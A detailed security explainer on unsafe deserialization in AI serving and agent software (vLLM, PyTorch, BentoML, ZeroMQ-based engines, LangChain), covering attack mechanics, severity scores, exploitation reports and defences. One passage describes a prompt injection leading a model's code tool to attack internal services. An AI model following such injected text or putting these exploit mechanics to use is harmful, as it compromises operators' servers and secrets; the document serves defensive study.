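A sparse tensor is a compact way to store an array that is mostly zeros. It records the array's size and the position and value of each nonzero entry. A dense tensor stores every entry. To make a 3 by 3 sparse tensor dense, a program reserves nine consecutive slots of memory, numbered 0 to 8, fills them with zeros and copies each value into its slot. If rows and columns are also numbered from 0, each value goes in slot 3 × row + column.

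| Row | Column | Value | Slot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Inside the grid |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | Inside the grid, in the last slot |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | Outside the grid |

The grid has no row 3, but the program still computes a slot number, 9. That slot is just past the end of the reserved memory, and the program overwrites whatever was there with a 4. The program should check that every row and column is at least 0 and less than 3. Checking only the slot number would not be enough, because an entry at row 0, column 5 would go into slot 5, which belongs to row 1, column 2, and corrupt the grid without writing outside it.

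An ordinary Python list would raise an error for slot 9, but PyTorch does the conversion in compiled code, which didn't check the positions again. The checks in step 3 ran at the right time, after loading and before the conversion, but they covered only the tensor's type and number format.

### The change in PyTorch 2.8.0

PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking sparse tensors when loading them, a change its release notes list as "Skip sparse tensor invariant validation when loading sparse Tensors from external storage". The advisory says, slightly inaccurately, that this version turned the checks off by default. PyTorch's general switch for these checks was already off by default in the documentation for version 2.2, PyTorch's *torch.sparse.check_sparse_tensor_invariants*, so earlier versions evidently checked a tensor while loading it even with the switch off.

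The notes list this under performance, so a developer who read only the backwards-incompatible changes before upgrading would have missed it. Checking every position takes time, so skipping the check makes sense for someone loading their own model files. But it was a poor default for vLLM, which used the same function on data from clients.

The affected versions fit this explanation. vLLM has supported prompt embeddings since version 0.9.0, but the advisory lists only versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1, presumably because 0.10.2 was the first to use the new PyTorch. The flaw could therefore appear without any change to vLLM's own loading code.

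vLLM could also have rejected sparse tensors altogether. Real embeddings contain few zeros, so a client gains little by sending them in sparse form.

### A crash, and possibly code execution

The advisory says that a malformed tensor can crash the server and "potentially" lead to code execution. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* makes the same distinction. Even a crash is serious, because one engine may serve many applications and a single request could stop them all.

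Code execution is plausible because a write outside the reserved memory may change an address that determines which code runs next. Such a write may also hit unused space and do nothing, or damage data the program needs and crash it. NVD classifies the flaw partly as a "write-what-where condition", meaning that an attacker can choose both the value written and its destination. An attacker would still need to know what was stored where in the server's memory, which operating systems deliberately make hard to predict. Neither the advisory nor NVD describes a working demonstration.

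Official assessments vary accordingly. The advisory's score of 8.8 out of 10 is based on a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an assessment dated November 24 in MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) rates the technical impact as "total". NIST counted only the effect on availability when it scored a later entry for the same missing check, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), although that entry's description mentions memory corruption. The lower assessment is closer to what the published evidence supports, but an operator deciding whether to upgrade should allow for the worse outcome.

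### Whether the feature had to be enabled

vLLM's documentation tells operators to enable prompt embeddings with a start-up option, `--enable-prompt-embeds`. DarkLight1337 (2025), a vLLM developer, had proposed the change that turned the feature off by default in May 2025, for version 0.9.0. The reason was speed, because supporting embeddings required an extra compilation step at start-up. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* already included the option in its launch command. All this suggests that only servers with the option on were vulnerable.

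The history of the fix suggests otherwise. According to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), the first fix only disabled prompt embeddings by default, which would have achieved nothing if the existing option had already kept them out. Miggo's *CVE-2025-62372*, which describes a related crash, offers a likely explanation. The functions that load embeddings did not check the option until a patch added that check. The older option apparently controlled whether the engine was prepared to use embeddings, while the code that received requests decoded them anyway.

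It is therefore safest to assume that every server running version 0.10.2 or later, but earlier than 0.11.1, was vulnerable regardless of its settings. From 0.11.1 on, the attack works only if the option is on.

### Whether the attacker needs an account

The severity score is based on an attacker with low privileges, such as an ordinary account or API key. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the vulnerable path as "unauthenticated", although Red Hat also scored the vulnerability as requiring low privileges.

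Both descriptions can be right, depending on how the operator has set up the server. *Security*, vLLM's security guide, treats the API key as optional. Without a key, anyone who can reach the server can send it a request. Setting a key protects the usual completions address but not `/invocations`, which leads to the same inference functions. The guide calls this "particularly concerning". If the affected versions behaved the same way, a key alone would not have kept strangers out. The assumption of low privileges fits a server behind a separate login system that checks every request, while Red Hat's description fits a server exposed directly to the network. Assuming no privileges would raise the original score from 8.8 to 9.8.

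In either case, the attacker has to control the `prompt_embeds` field. Someone chatting with a company's assistant normally can't set it, because the application writes the request and includes the user's words as text. Prompt injection doesn't help either, since the model's output doesn't go to this loader. The risk is greater if the application forwards a client's entire JSON request to the engine.

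### Later fixes

Disabling the feature by default did not protect operators who needed it. vLLM added a real check of the positions in version 0.13.0, which the advisory reproduced by OSV described on January 8, 2026. The remaining flaw did not get its own identifier, CVE-2026-56340, until June 20. Until then, a scanner that looked only for CVE-2025-62164 would have reported versions 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 as fixed.

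The new check also had a gap. It relied on PyTorch's general switch, which applies to the whole process. vLLM turned the switch on, loaded the tensor and restored the previous setting. But a chat request can contain several embeddings, which vLLM may load at the same time. If the first load finishes and turns the switch off while the second is still in progress, the second tensor goes unchecked.

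NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) describes this flaw, which affects versions from 0.20.2rc0 up to but not including 0.26.0 when prompt embeddings are enabled. Its severity score is 6.3 on a newer version of the scoring scale, based on an attack that requires no privileges and has a low impact on availability. A safety check shouldn't depend on a setting that another request can change. PyTorch lets a programmer request the check for a single tensor when constructing it, according to its *check_sparse_tensor_invariants*.

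Even a sparse tensor with valid positions can exhaust memory when converted to dense form, because it declares its own size. A tensor with one entry might declare a million rows and a million columns, and at four bytes per number, the dense version would need four terabytes. vLLM's security guide warns that a few hundred bytes can expand into hundreds of gigabytes this way. The engine now calculates the dense size before calling `to_dense()` and by default rejects anything above 2 GiB.

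Some other crashes involve embeddings but not sparse tensors:

| Flaw | Cause | Affected vLLM versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62372 | Embeddings of the wrong shape | 0.5.5 to before 0.11.1 by default; later ones with embeddings enabled | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-55514 | Embeddings without text, on models that use a position-encoding method called M-RoPE | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 0.24.0 |

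The first of these had the same kind of incomplete fix, as vLLM's *DoS via incorrect shape of multimodal embedding inputs* (2026) acknowledges. The second, described in OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026), is a failed internal check, not a deserialization flaw. An operator who accepts prompt embeddings needs version 0.26.0 or later to have all of these fixes. vLLM's documentation still advises enabling the feature only for trusted users.

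### What `weights_only` restricts

vLLM's developers had taken a precaution against malicious pickles. With `weights_only=True`, `torch.load()` accepts only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary tensors and a few simple types, and it can't import anything else that the pickle names. This blocks the usual pickle attack. PyTorch has used the setting by default since version 2.6, unless a developer supplies a different pickle module.

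The setting is an allowlist, so it restricts which functions can run but doesn't check whether the numbers passed to them are valid. It permits sparse tensors, including one that refers to row 3 of a three-row grid, where the rows are numbered 0 to 2. This made the sparse tensor a gadget, like the calendar's `Feed` class.

PyTorch's serialization guide now says that `weights_only` does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption "might still be possible". It also warns that a successful load can produce unexpected objects that later code mishandles, such as when code builds a sparse tensor from loaded positions and values, then reads or writes out of bounds. In vLLM, the loader had already built the sparse tensor, but the same out-of-bounds access was possible.

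The allowlist had also failed once. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, an attacker could run commands through `torch.load()` even with `weights_only=True`, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434*. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) dates the advisory to April 18, 2025. According to Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-32434*, Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, pointed out that PyTorch's security page had described loading with this setting as safe. Developers who had chosen the setting to avoid pickle attacks were therefore still vulnerable.

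That bypass doesn't explain the vLLM flaw, since PyTorch 2.8.0 already contained the fix. The attack on vLLM succeeded even though the restriction worked as intended.

### A server that unpickled web requests

BentoML, a Python library for serving models over the web, had a simpler and more dangerous flaw, CVE-2025-27520. Its `deserialize_value()` function passed data from an HTTP request to Python's ordinary pickle loader, with no allowlist. OSV's *CVE-2025-27520* (2025) states that any unauthenticated user could run code on the server and that version 1.4.3 fixed the flaw.

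BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution vulnerability reported in BentoML* reproduces the function, which unpickled the data whenever a certain field was missing from the accompanying metadata. As with LangGraph's checkpoints, the data determined which decoder ran, but here a stranger on the network could send it without access to any stored data.

Sources disagree about which version introduced the flaw. *CVE-2025-27520* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists versions 1.3.4 to 1.4.2 as affected, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-14902 · Bentoml · Bentoml* (2025) starts the range at 1.3.8. It is safest to treat the longer range as vulnerable, especially as the fix is the same.

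INCIBE rates the BentoML vulnerability 9.8 in severity. An attacker only has to reach BentoML's web interface, which an operator may well have opened to the public. Checkmarx, a security company, considers the presence of a vulnerable version alone a significant sign of risk, because people install BentoML to serve requests. That inference is more reasonable for BentoML than it would be for LangChain.

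### Pickled messages between a server's own processes

A large model may need several chips or machines, so a serving engine often consists of many processes that send each other messages. Several engines use the messaging library ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version includes a function, `recv_pyobj()`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025), a report published by Oligo Security on November 13, describes how this function spread through AI software. In 2024, Oligo's researchers found it in Meta's Llama Stack, where it read messages from network sockets (connection points for other programs) that required no authentication, so anyone who could connect could run code. They then found nearly identical code in other engines and traced much of it to copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular engine, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM",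 and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Project | Flaw | Response | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | 0.0.41 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine, V1, replaced V0 as the default | 0.8.0 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Authentication codes on messages | 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Msgpack instead of pickle | 25.6 |
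| SGLang | No identifier in the report | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 | None as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No identifier in the report | Still vulnerable as of November 2025 | None as of November 2025 |

Some of these responses protect better than others. A JSON message decodes to plain data, so it can't name a function to call. The same is true of msgpack without custom record types like LangGraph's. NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a code computed from the message and a secret key. If the receiver checks the code before unpickling, this blocks messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over one process and its key can still run commands on the others. vLLM changed its default engine but did not repair the old one, V0, so operators who chose to keep using it remained vulnerable.

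Unlike the tensor flaw, these attacks had public demonstrations of code execution. Lumelsky's report includes recordings of it on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max.

The main obstacle for an attacker is reaching the socket. Outsiders have no reason to connect to it, and on an isolated network they can't unless they have already broken into another machine there. But a single short setting makes a ZeroMQ socket listen on every network interface, which exposes it to the internet if the machine has a public address and no firewall. Developers can easily make this mistake when an engine runs on several machines, because its processes have to accept connections from other machines.

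The receiving process expects a pickled object, so the attacker can send one directly without hiding anything in a prompt or metadata field, and escaping would not help. This is deserialization of untrusted data, though strictly speaking it isn't object injection. The developers mistakenly assumed that only their own processes would connect.

Fixing the ZeroMQ code does not make an engine's internal network safe to expose. vLLM's security guide describes all communication between machines as insecure by default and tells operators to isolate it. Part of the reason is that PyTorch's distributed computing system accepts connections from anywhere without checking who is sending. One of its components listens on all network interfaces by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. The guide also warns that vLLM loads files from its cache directories without verifying them, some of which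 are in formats that can run code. Anyone who can write to those directories may therefore be able to take over the server.

The guide describes one way a chat user might reach an internal socket. vLLM can give a model a demonstration tool that runs Python code in a container, and by default nothing stops that container from connecting to other machines on the network. A prompt injection could lead the model to write code that sends a malicious message to an internal service. This would work only if the operator had enabled the tool, which is off by default, and the container could reach a vulnerable service.

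## How common the flaw is and whether it has been exploited

Nobody seems to have counted the applications that are vulnerable to serialized-object injection. Researchers have counted published vulnerabilities in AI software, and many involve deserialization. But those counts either cover only flaws in loading model files, which an attacker publishes for others to load, or combine them with flaws that a user's input can reach.

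### What the vulnerability counts cover

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, studied software for every stage of building and running language models. They searched for the names of popular, actively maintained GitHub projects in public vulnerability databases, on the bug-bounty platform Huntr and in four security companies' reports, and found 4,157 records. After discarding irrelevant records, duplicates and anything from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they read the remaining 597 by hand. Of these, 529, from 77 projects, were relevant and detailed enough to use.

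Of the 529 flaws, 431 were classed as traditional, such as cross-site scripting, and 98 (18.5%) as specific to language models. In 54 of the 98, software mishandled resources such as model files, prompt templates and datasets. Of those 54, 28 involved unsafe deserialization when a program loads a model.

The 28 cases don't show how common injection through user input is. Wang and colleagues give the example of a function in Hugging Face's transformers library that could load a malicious pickle along with a model. To exploit that flaw, an attacker has to get someone to load a file, and the program loading it expects the file to contain objects, whereas in LangChain the application expected plain data.

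Some flaws of the LangChain type may be elsewhere in the study. A category called "Others" contains 45 traditional vulnerabilities, including deserialization flaws and unrelated problems such as unsafe file uploads. The study doesn't count the deserialization flaws separately, and some of them may not involve user input either. In another 24 cases, software relied too heavily on a model's output. Prompt injection led to code injection in 11 of these and to four other kinds of attack in the rest, but none of these five kinds is deserialization.

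About two thirds of the 529 came from Huntr, so the totals partly reflect what bounty hunters chose to examine. The LangChain flaw from December 2025 is probably missing, since the study's access date for several of the company reports is May 2025.

A newer study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), covers the right period. Its 295 GitHub advisories date from January 2025 to January 2026 and mention language models or related software. The label for deserialization of untrusted data, CWE-502, appeared 22 times, level with command injection and just behind code injection, at 24. In a random sample of 100 advisories chosen for closer examination, it appeared nine times. Deserialization is therefore one of the more common flaws in this software, at 7% to 9% of advisories. One of the study's examples is the vLLM tensor flaw, which a client can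 trigger with a request, but the study doesn't report how many of the 22 were like it and how many involved model files.

Shifat and colleagues also labelled each of the 100 advisories with risk categories from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, and listed every pairing of a category and a weakness that occurred at least four times. Deserialization occurred five times with supply-chain risks and four times with poisoned data or models. Its pairing with prompt injection isn't on the list, so it occurred at most three times. This suggests that published advisories rarely describe prompt injection as the route to a deserializer. It is weaker evidence about ordinary web requests, which wouldn't be labelled as prompt injection.

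No study published by early December 2026 seems to count injection through user input in agent frameworks separately. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses or supports language models, but the dataset is meant to test how well models can repair them, so it is a poor guide to how often each flaw occurs.

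New cases of unsafe deserialization are still appearing. In October 2026, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reported a critical flaw, CVE-2026-105192, in LMCache, which stores a model's intermediate results so that serving engines can reuse them. In multiprocess mode, versions from 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6 let an attacker without an account run code. The flaw is in the message channel, so it resembles the ZeroMQ cases more than the LangChain one.

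People also still publish pickled model files. *DITTO* (2026) found them in 929 recently created, popular repositories on Hugging Face, 9.3% of those examined. Hugging Face's scanner returned valid results for 8,859 of the files, marking 21 as unsafe and 2,998 as needing caution.

### Downloads and exposed servers

Reports on the LangChain flaw often mention the library's popularity. In December 2025, the security company Hive Pro put LangChain's total downloads at more than 847 million (Hive Pro, 2025). The number of applications that use LangChain can be very different. If a company's build server reinstalls the package 20 times each working day, one application accounts for about 5,000 downloads a year. Downloads can also undercount use, because a company may download the package once and copy it to hundreds of servers.

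The total also includes every version since the library's release and every kind of use, including student projects and abandoned prototypes. Even an exact count of current applications would not show how many meet all the conditions for an attack, from a free-form field to a class with an effect useful to an attacker. Multiplying 847 million by a guessed percentage would therefore give a meaningless number.

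The figure does show that the library is used widely enough to interest attackers. Even if only a small fraction of the applications using it were vulnerable, that could still be many applications, especially since the flaw was in LangChain's core, as Cyata's post stresses.

Internet scans give better figures for some AI software, but not for libraries. Wang and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to find 353,211 addresses that appeared to run one of 21 projects. Of the 63,243 services that responded, 28,870 (45.6%) appeared to have at least one remotely exploitable vulnerability. They judged this from version numbers and didn't test whether an attack would work.

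That 45.6% covers every kind of remotely exploitable flaw, and three programs, Ollama, Open WebUI and Dify, account for 91.6% of the vulnerable services. The researchers could identify such programs remotely because each one displays something distinctive, such as the words "Ollama is running". Applications built with LangChain normally have no such common marker, because each developer decides what visitors see. The study gives details for eight projects, which do not include LangChain or LangGraph. Estimating how many applications are exposed to object injection would require sampling real ones and tracing the paths from their inputs to a loader.

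### Reports of real attacks

As of early December 2026, nearly a year after the advisory, there appears to be no public report of a real attack through CVE-2025-68664. OffSeq lists no known exploits in the wild, and Rescana, another security company, reported no confirmed use by an advanced hacking group. Working attack code is public, however. Exploit-Intel, which tracks such code, lists one working demonstration and one write-up for the flaw.

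The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorts vulnerabilities into those with no known exploitation, those with a public demonstration and those under active attack. According to GCVE's copy of the record, CISA put the LangChain flaw in the public demonstration group. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) gives a March 6, 2026 rating of "none" for LangGraph's msgpack flaw. That rating is a poor guide to the current situation because Porat published the route through SQLite three months later.

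CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used, and AI software now appears in it regularly. By August 27, 2026, the catalogue listed six flaws in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (Paganini, 2026) describes the one added that month as code injection. On September 2, CISA added seven more entries, including flaws in LiteLLM, which connects applications to different models, the web framework Starlette and the workflow tool Kestra, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure* (Callahan, 2026) attributes these three to faulty authentication checks. The two accounts disagree about some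 of the other entries, but neither describes an object injection. No report by early December indicates that CISA had added CVE-2025-68664.

A flaw's absence from the catalogue is only weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it. Between August 19 and 31, CrowdSec saw attempts from 275 internet addresses to exploit another Langflow flaw, which lets an attacker read files from the server. The catalogue's August 27 version didn't list that flaw.

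Honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, can reveal activity that no victim has reported. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoys for LangChain, Langflow, LiteLLM, Ollama and other services. It groups its findings into three patterns: attacks on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, prompt injection by attackers who can't see the reply, and the use of tools adapted to AI systems after a break-in. Object injection isn't one of the three, though a prompt injection could in principle carry an object description. GreyNoise (2026) recorded 91,403 attack sessions on Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One of the two campaigns it singled out used server-side request forgery, the type of forced connection that LangChain's Bedrock class also allowed.

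Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports that the company's sensors recorded almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to make LiteLLM send its master key and its model providers' credentials to a server the attackers controlled. Someone exploiting LangChain would want much the same thing. LiteLLM has a known address for testing connections, so an attacker can send the same request to every installation. An attacker who wants keys from a LangChain application must first find a suitable field, which differs between applications. This may be the main reason for the lack of reported attacks using the LangChain flaw, even though CISA marks it as one that attackers could exploit automatically.

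Attacks may also have happened unnoticed. A stolen key might leave the system in what looks like an ordinary reply or model request, and a stored object might do its damage weeks after it arrived. Honeypots that imitate only a web interface also can't show what happens when a real agent saves a message and loads it again.

### Why the severity scores differ

The official record, MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), gives the project's score for CVE-2025-68664 as 9.3 out of 10. NIST, which runs the US vulnerability database, added an assessment on January 13, 2026 that scores it 8.2. Red Hat also scores it 9.3.

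The three assessments differ only on scope, which CVSS calls "changed" if an attack can affect components beyond the vulnerable one, as AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-68664 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) explains. The project and Red Hat chose "changed", and NIST chose "unchanged". When scope is changed, CVSS uses a different formula for impact and multiplies the total by 1.08. CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place.

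| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of attack | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Sum | 8.10 | 8.60 |
| Multiplier | None | 1.08 |
| Final score | 8.2 | 9.3 |

Either choice is defensible. The keys that LangChain's loader could fetch often open other systems, such as a database or an Amazon account, which favours "changed". But the library runs inside the application and reads only variables that the application could already read, and using a stolen key elsewhere is a further attack, which favours "unchanged". NIST's choice seems to fit the theft of a secret better, while the project's seems to fit the Bedrock class, which can contact other machines directly. The published scores don't include reasons, so it isn't clear which effect each assessor had in mind.

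The disagreement matters mostly to organisations that set repair deadlines by severity label, because a score of 9.3 counts as critical and 8.2 as high. According to Callahan, US federal agencies now set deadlines by other factors, including whether a flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether attackers can automate it and how exposed the system is.

CVELogic's *CVE-2025-68665* gives the JavaScript flaw a third score, 8.6. This score also assumes changed scope, but it assumes no impact on integrity, while the Python scores assume a low impact.

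### Exploit-prediction scores

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days, which severity scores don't measure. In June 2026, Exploit-Intel listed an EPSS score of 0.0194, or about 1.9%, for CVE-2025-68664. That was higher than the scores of 83.5% of vulnerabilities, since most score very low.

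If the probability stayed at 1.9% and each 30-day period were independent, the chance of at least one observed attempt in a year would be about 21%. Neither assumption is reliable, because a single widely shared attack tool could raise the probability overnight. The estimate covers attempts anywhere in the world and does not show whether a particular application is vulnerable.

The JavaScript flaw scored much lower. CVELogic lists 0.06% on April 24, 2026, 0.04% on May 21 and 0.07% a day later. The two flaws have nearly the same cause and became public on the same day, yet the June score for Python was almost 28 times the May score for JavaScript. EPSS draws on signals such as public attack code, so the gap may largely reflect how much attention each flaw has received. The lower score isn't evidence that an application using the JavaScript library is safer.

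## Defences and how to check them

A team can't tell from a severity or prediction score whether its own application is vulnerable. It can stop an attack by blocking any of the steps between the attacker gaining control of the serialized data's structure and the rebuilt object doing harm. Defences at the early steps work even against undiscovered gadgets, and later ones limit the damage if an earlier defence fails.

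### Reducing input to a fixed schema

A schema lists the fields that a program accepts and the type of each. Suppose the calendar's notes need only a room and a colour. The web interface can then build a new dictionary before it passes anything to the framework:

```
def clean_note(data):
    note = {"room": data["room"], "colour": data["colour"]}
    if not all(type(v) is str for v in note.values()):
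        raise ValueError("A note may contain only text")
    return note
```

The function drops `$make` if a user adds it as an extra field, and raises an error if the user puts an object description inside `room`. Copying the wanted fields is safer than deleting the dangerous ones, because a function that deletes `$make` has to search every level of nesting for it and for every other reserved key.

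Tool results and document metadata need the same treatment. In a chat application, the server should also set each message's role itself. If the schema accepts a role from the client, a user can forge a system message even when there is no deserialization flaw.

Schemas rule out free-form data, which some applications need. Those applications can store it as a single JSON string, which LangChain's loader returns unchanged, and parse it with an ordinary JSON parser after loading. The database then can't easily search inside the string, and the protection is lost if a developer later parses it before the framework saves it. Schemas also fail when a developer lets one field accept anything or configures the validation library to keep unknown fields.

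### Formats that can't name a class

The calendar could store its reminders as plain JSON and rebuild each one by calling `Reminder` with the saved text and hour. The program's own code would then choose the class, and the stored data would supply only the values. A chat application can store each message's role and text in the same way. Developers have to write and maintain a conversion function for each class, and they lose the protection if they later store the class name in the data and use it to look up the class.

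A server could accept prompt embeddings in a data-only format such as safetensors and never load a pickle from a client. It would still have to check the embeddings' size and shape. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) attributes the vLLM flaw to insufficient validation of serialized tensors, and an attacker could exploit that flaw without using a forbidden class or function.

Experience with model files suggests that a safer format spreads slowly. Casey and colleagues found that when Hugging Face's conversion tool proposed adding a safetensors copy of a model, most developers ignored the proposal. Some who adopted the format reported loading errors or worse performance after conversion. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found that about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories still contained a pickled model in March 2025. This share is much higher than *DITTO*'s partly because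 it includes repositories of any age. Owners who convert a model often keep the pickle next to the new file.

A safe format protects a program only if the program rejects unsafe ones. As LangGraph's fallback to JSON showed, a serializer that can't encode a value should raise an error instead of switching to a format with weaker guarantees. An unusual value can then stop an agent, so developers need to decide in advance which values to clean up or reject.

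### Signing stored state

A signature protects stored data from changes between saving and loading. The program stores an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key, next to the data and checks it before decoding anything. An attacker who can write to the database then also needs the key to forge a checkpoint. NVIDIA added HMACs to TensorRT-LLM's messages.

The signature has to cover everything that affects loading, including LangGraph's format labels. It should also cover the thread ID, or an attacker could copy a validly signed checkpoint from one conversation to another. Even then, the attacker could restore an older checkpoint from the same thread unless the program records the latest version separately.

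LangChain offers a serializer for LangGraph that encrypts saved state, known as checkpoints. Encryption hides the contents, but it detects changes only if the method also authenticates the data. A team that uses encryption or signing should test whether the loader still accepts unprotected checkpoints, perhaps so that it can read old ones. If it does, an attacker can submit a forged checkpoint without encrypting or signing it.

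A signature also certifies attacker data that the application itself saved. Suppose a user attaches a note that imitates a `LogFile`, and the calendar signs and saves it without escaping it. When the calendar loads the note, the signature is valid and the reviver wipes the file. The December LangChain advisory in OSV warns about trusting an application's own output in this way. For the same reason, signing all existing checkpoints during an upgrade would certify any injected data already in them.

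### A separate allowlist for each call

LangChain lets developers choose the permitted classes each time they call `load()`. Code that reloads a chat history needs only message classes, while code that loads saved prompts needs templates. A single list for the whole application would let an attacker inject a template through the chat history. If the data should contain no objects, developers can pass an empty list, which makes the loader raise an error on any object, according to LangChain's reference. According to the May advisory in OSV, future versions will require developers to state which objects a call may build.

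The settings are easy to misread because `None` means different things in different places. In `load()`, leaving the allowlist as `None` selects the default, `"core"`. In LangGraph's msgpack setting, `None` selects strict mode and `True` selects the permissive default. A developer can also widen the default list in `load()` by accident, because supplying extra import mappings permits the classes in those mappings too. According to GCVE's copy of the March advisory, a custom function for decoding msgpack's special types can bypass LangGraph's allowlist.

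Developers may also turn an allowlist off because it is inconvenient. Kellas and colleagues report that flair, a text-processing library, explicitly disables PyTorch's `weights_only` restriction because its own models need functions that the restriction blocks. Even a short allowlist doesn't check constructor arguments, such as the address in `Feed`, so these need a separate check.

### Restricting pickle with PickleBall

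A general allowlist for pickle is hard to write because different libraries need different functions. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that the restricted loaders used in machine learning are specialised to particular libraries. Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, automatically generates an allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code.

Suppose the calendar pickles its reminders, and each `Reminder` has an attribute of class `Alarm`. The class `Alarm` has a `__reduce__` method that tells pickle to rebuild an alarm by calling the function `make_alarm`. PickleBall would work out the policy like this:

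1. It starts with `Reminder`, the class that the program expects. This class has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall permits pickles to import it, then queues its subclasses and the types of its attributes, including `Alarm`.
2. It reaches `Alarm` and finds the `__reduce__` method. It permits pickles to import and call `make_alarm`, and queues the types of that function's arguments.
3. It continues until the queue is empty.

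Python's functions for running system commands never enter the list, because no reminder needs them. Neither does `LogFile`, although the calendar contains it.

PickleBall's analysis sometimes misses a class that a harmless file mentions, so its loader replaces any unlisted name with a placeholder and continues. The loader raises an error only if something later calls or uses the placeholder, which means a file with unused training metadata can still load.

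Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless and 84 malicious model files. ModelScan and ModelTracer are scanners, which flag suspicious files but don't restrict loading.

| Tool | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` loader | 0 | 95 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 |

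PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless files. Of the 51 failures, 44 involved two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, mostly because their files refer to the same class by inconsistent names. Excluding all files for those two versions, PickleBall loaded 182 of 189, or 96%. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds. Loading took 1.75% longer at the median, but the comparison was with the slower of Python's two pickle implementations, so the slowdown would be greater for a program that uses the faster one.

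The perfect score on malicious files is limited evidence of PickleBall's security, because nearly all of the files came from earlier collections of malware and nobody had designed them to get past it. Each policy also allowed 61 to 64 functions to run, while the models in the test used only 2 to 11. An attacker might find a harmful combination among the unused functions, a possibility that Kellas and colleagues leave for further research.

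PickleBall also requires the expected class to be known before loading. That suits a server that should receive one tensor, but not a cache that may hold the result of any step in an agent. For such a cache, removing pickle is the better solution.

### Keeping secrets and the network out of reach

An injected object can do less damage if the process that loads it has no secrets and can't contact other machines. A small separate process could load saved conversations and pass them as plain text to the main program, which holds the API keys. The two processes should communicate in a data-only format, or the main program would have to deserialize objects too. The separate process is another component to maintain, and it slows each load a little.

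Many agents have a model provider's key in the same process that loads their state. A company can instead keep the key in a gateway that adds it to outgoing requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still spend the company's money through the gateway, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Restricting outgoing connections to a list of permitted destinations would have blocked the request that LangChain's Bedrock class made to an attacker's address. The list might contain only the model gateway and the database. It should exclude the internal address from which cloud servers obtain credentials. The restriction fails if the attacker can send data through a permitted destination, and it's impractical for an agent that must browse the web, unless the browsing happens in a separate process.

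In *JANUS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well such restrictions work by testing defences on 16 vulnerable installations of six Java and PHP applications, none of them AI systems. Their own system, Janus, uses language models to write and revise a set of rules for each installation, but the finished rules run without a model.

| Defence | Where it acts | Attacks that still worked | Function tests passed |
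|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity with standard rules | Web request | 55.0% | 88.3% |
| Tetragon | Operating system | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| Janus | Request, loader and operating system | 6.2% | 98.4% |

Tetragon blocked new processes, external connections, and writes outside the data directories. This stopped far more attacks than the request filter but made nearly a fifth of the tests of normal features fail. Its protection also depended on the attacker's goal. On 12 of the installations, the share of successful attacks rose from 12.5% to 36.8% when attackers aimed for a different effect, such as changing data that the application was allowed to change. Restrictions tailored to each application stopped more attacks and broke fewer features. The figures may not apply to Python agents, but the trade-off between blocking attacks and breaking features probably does.

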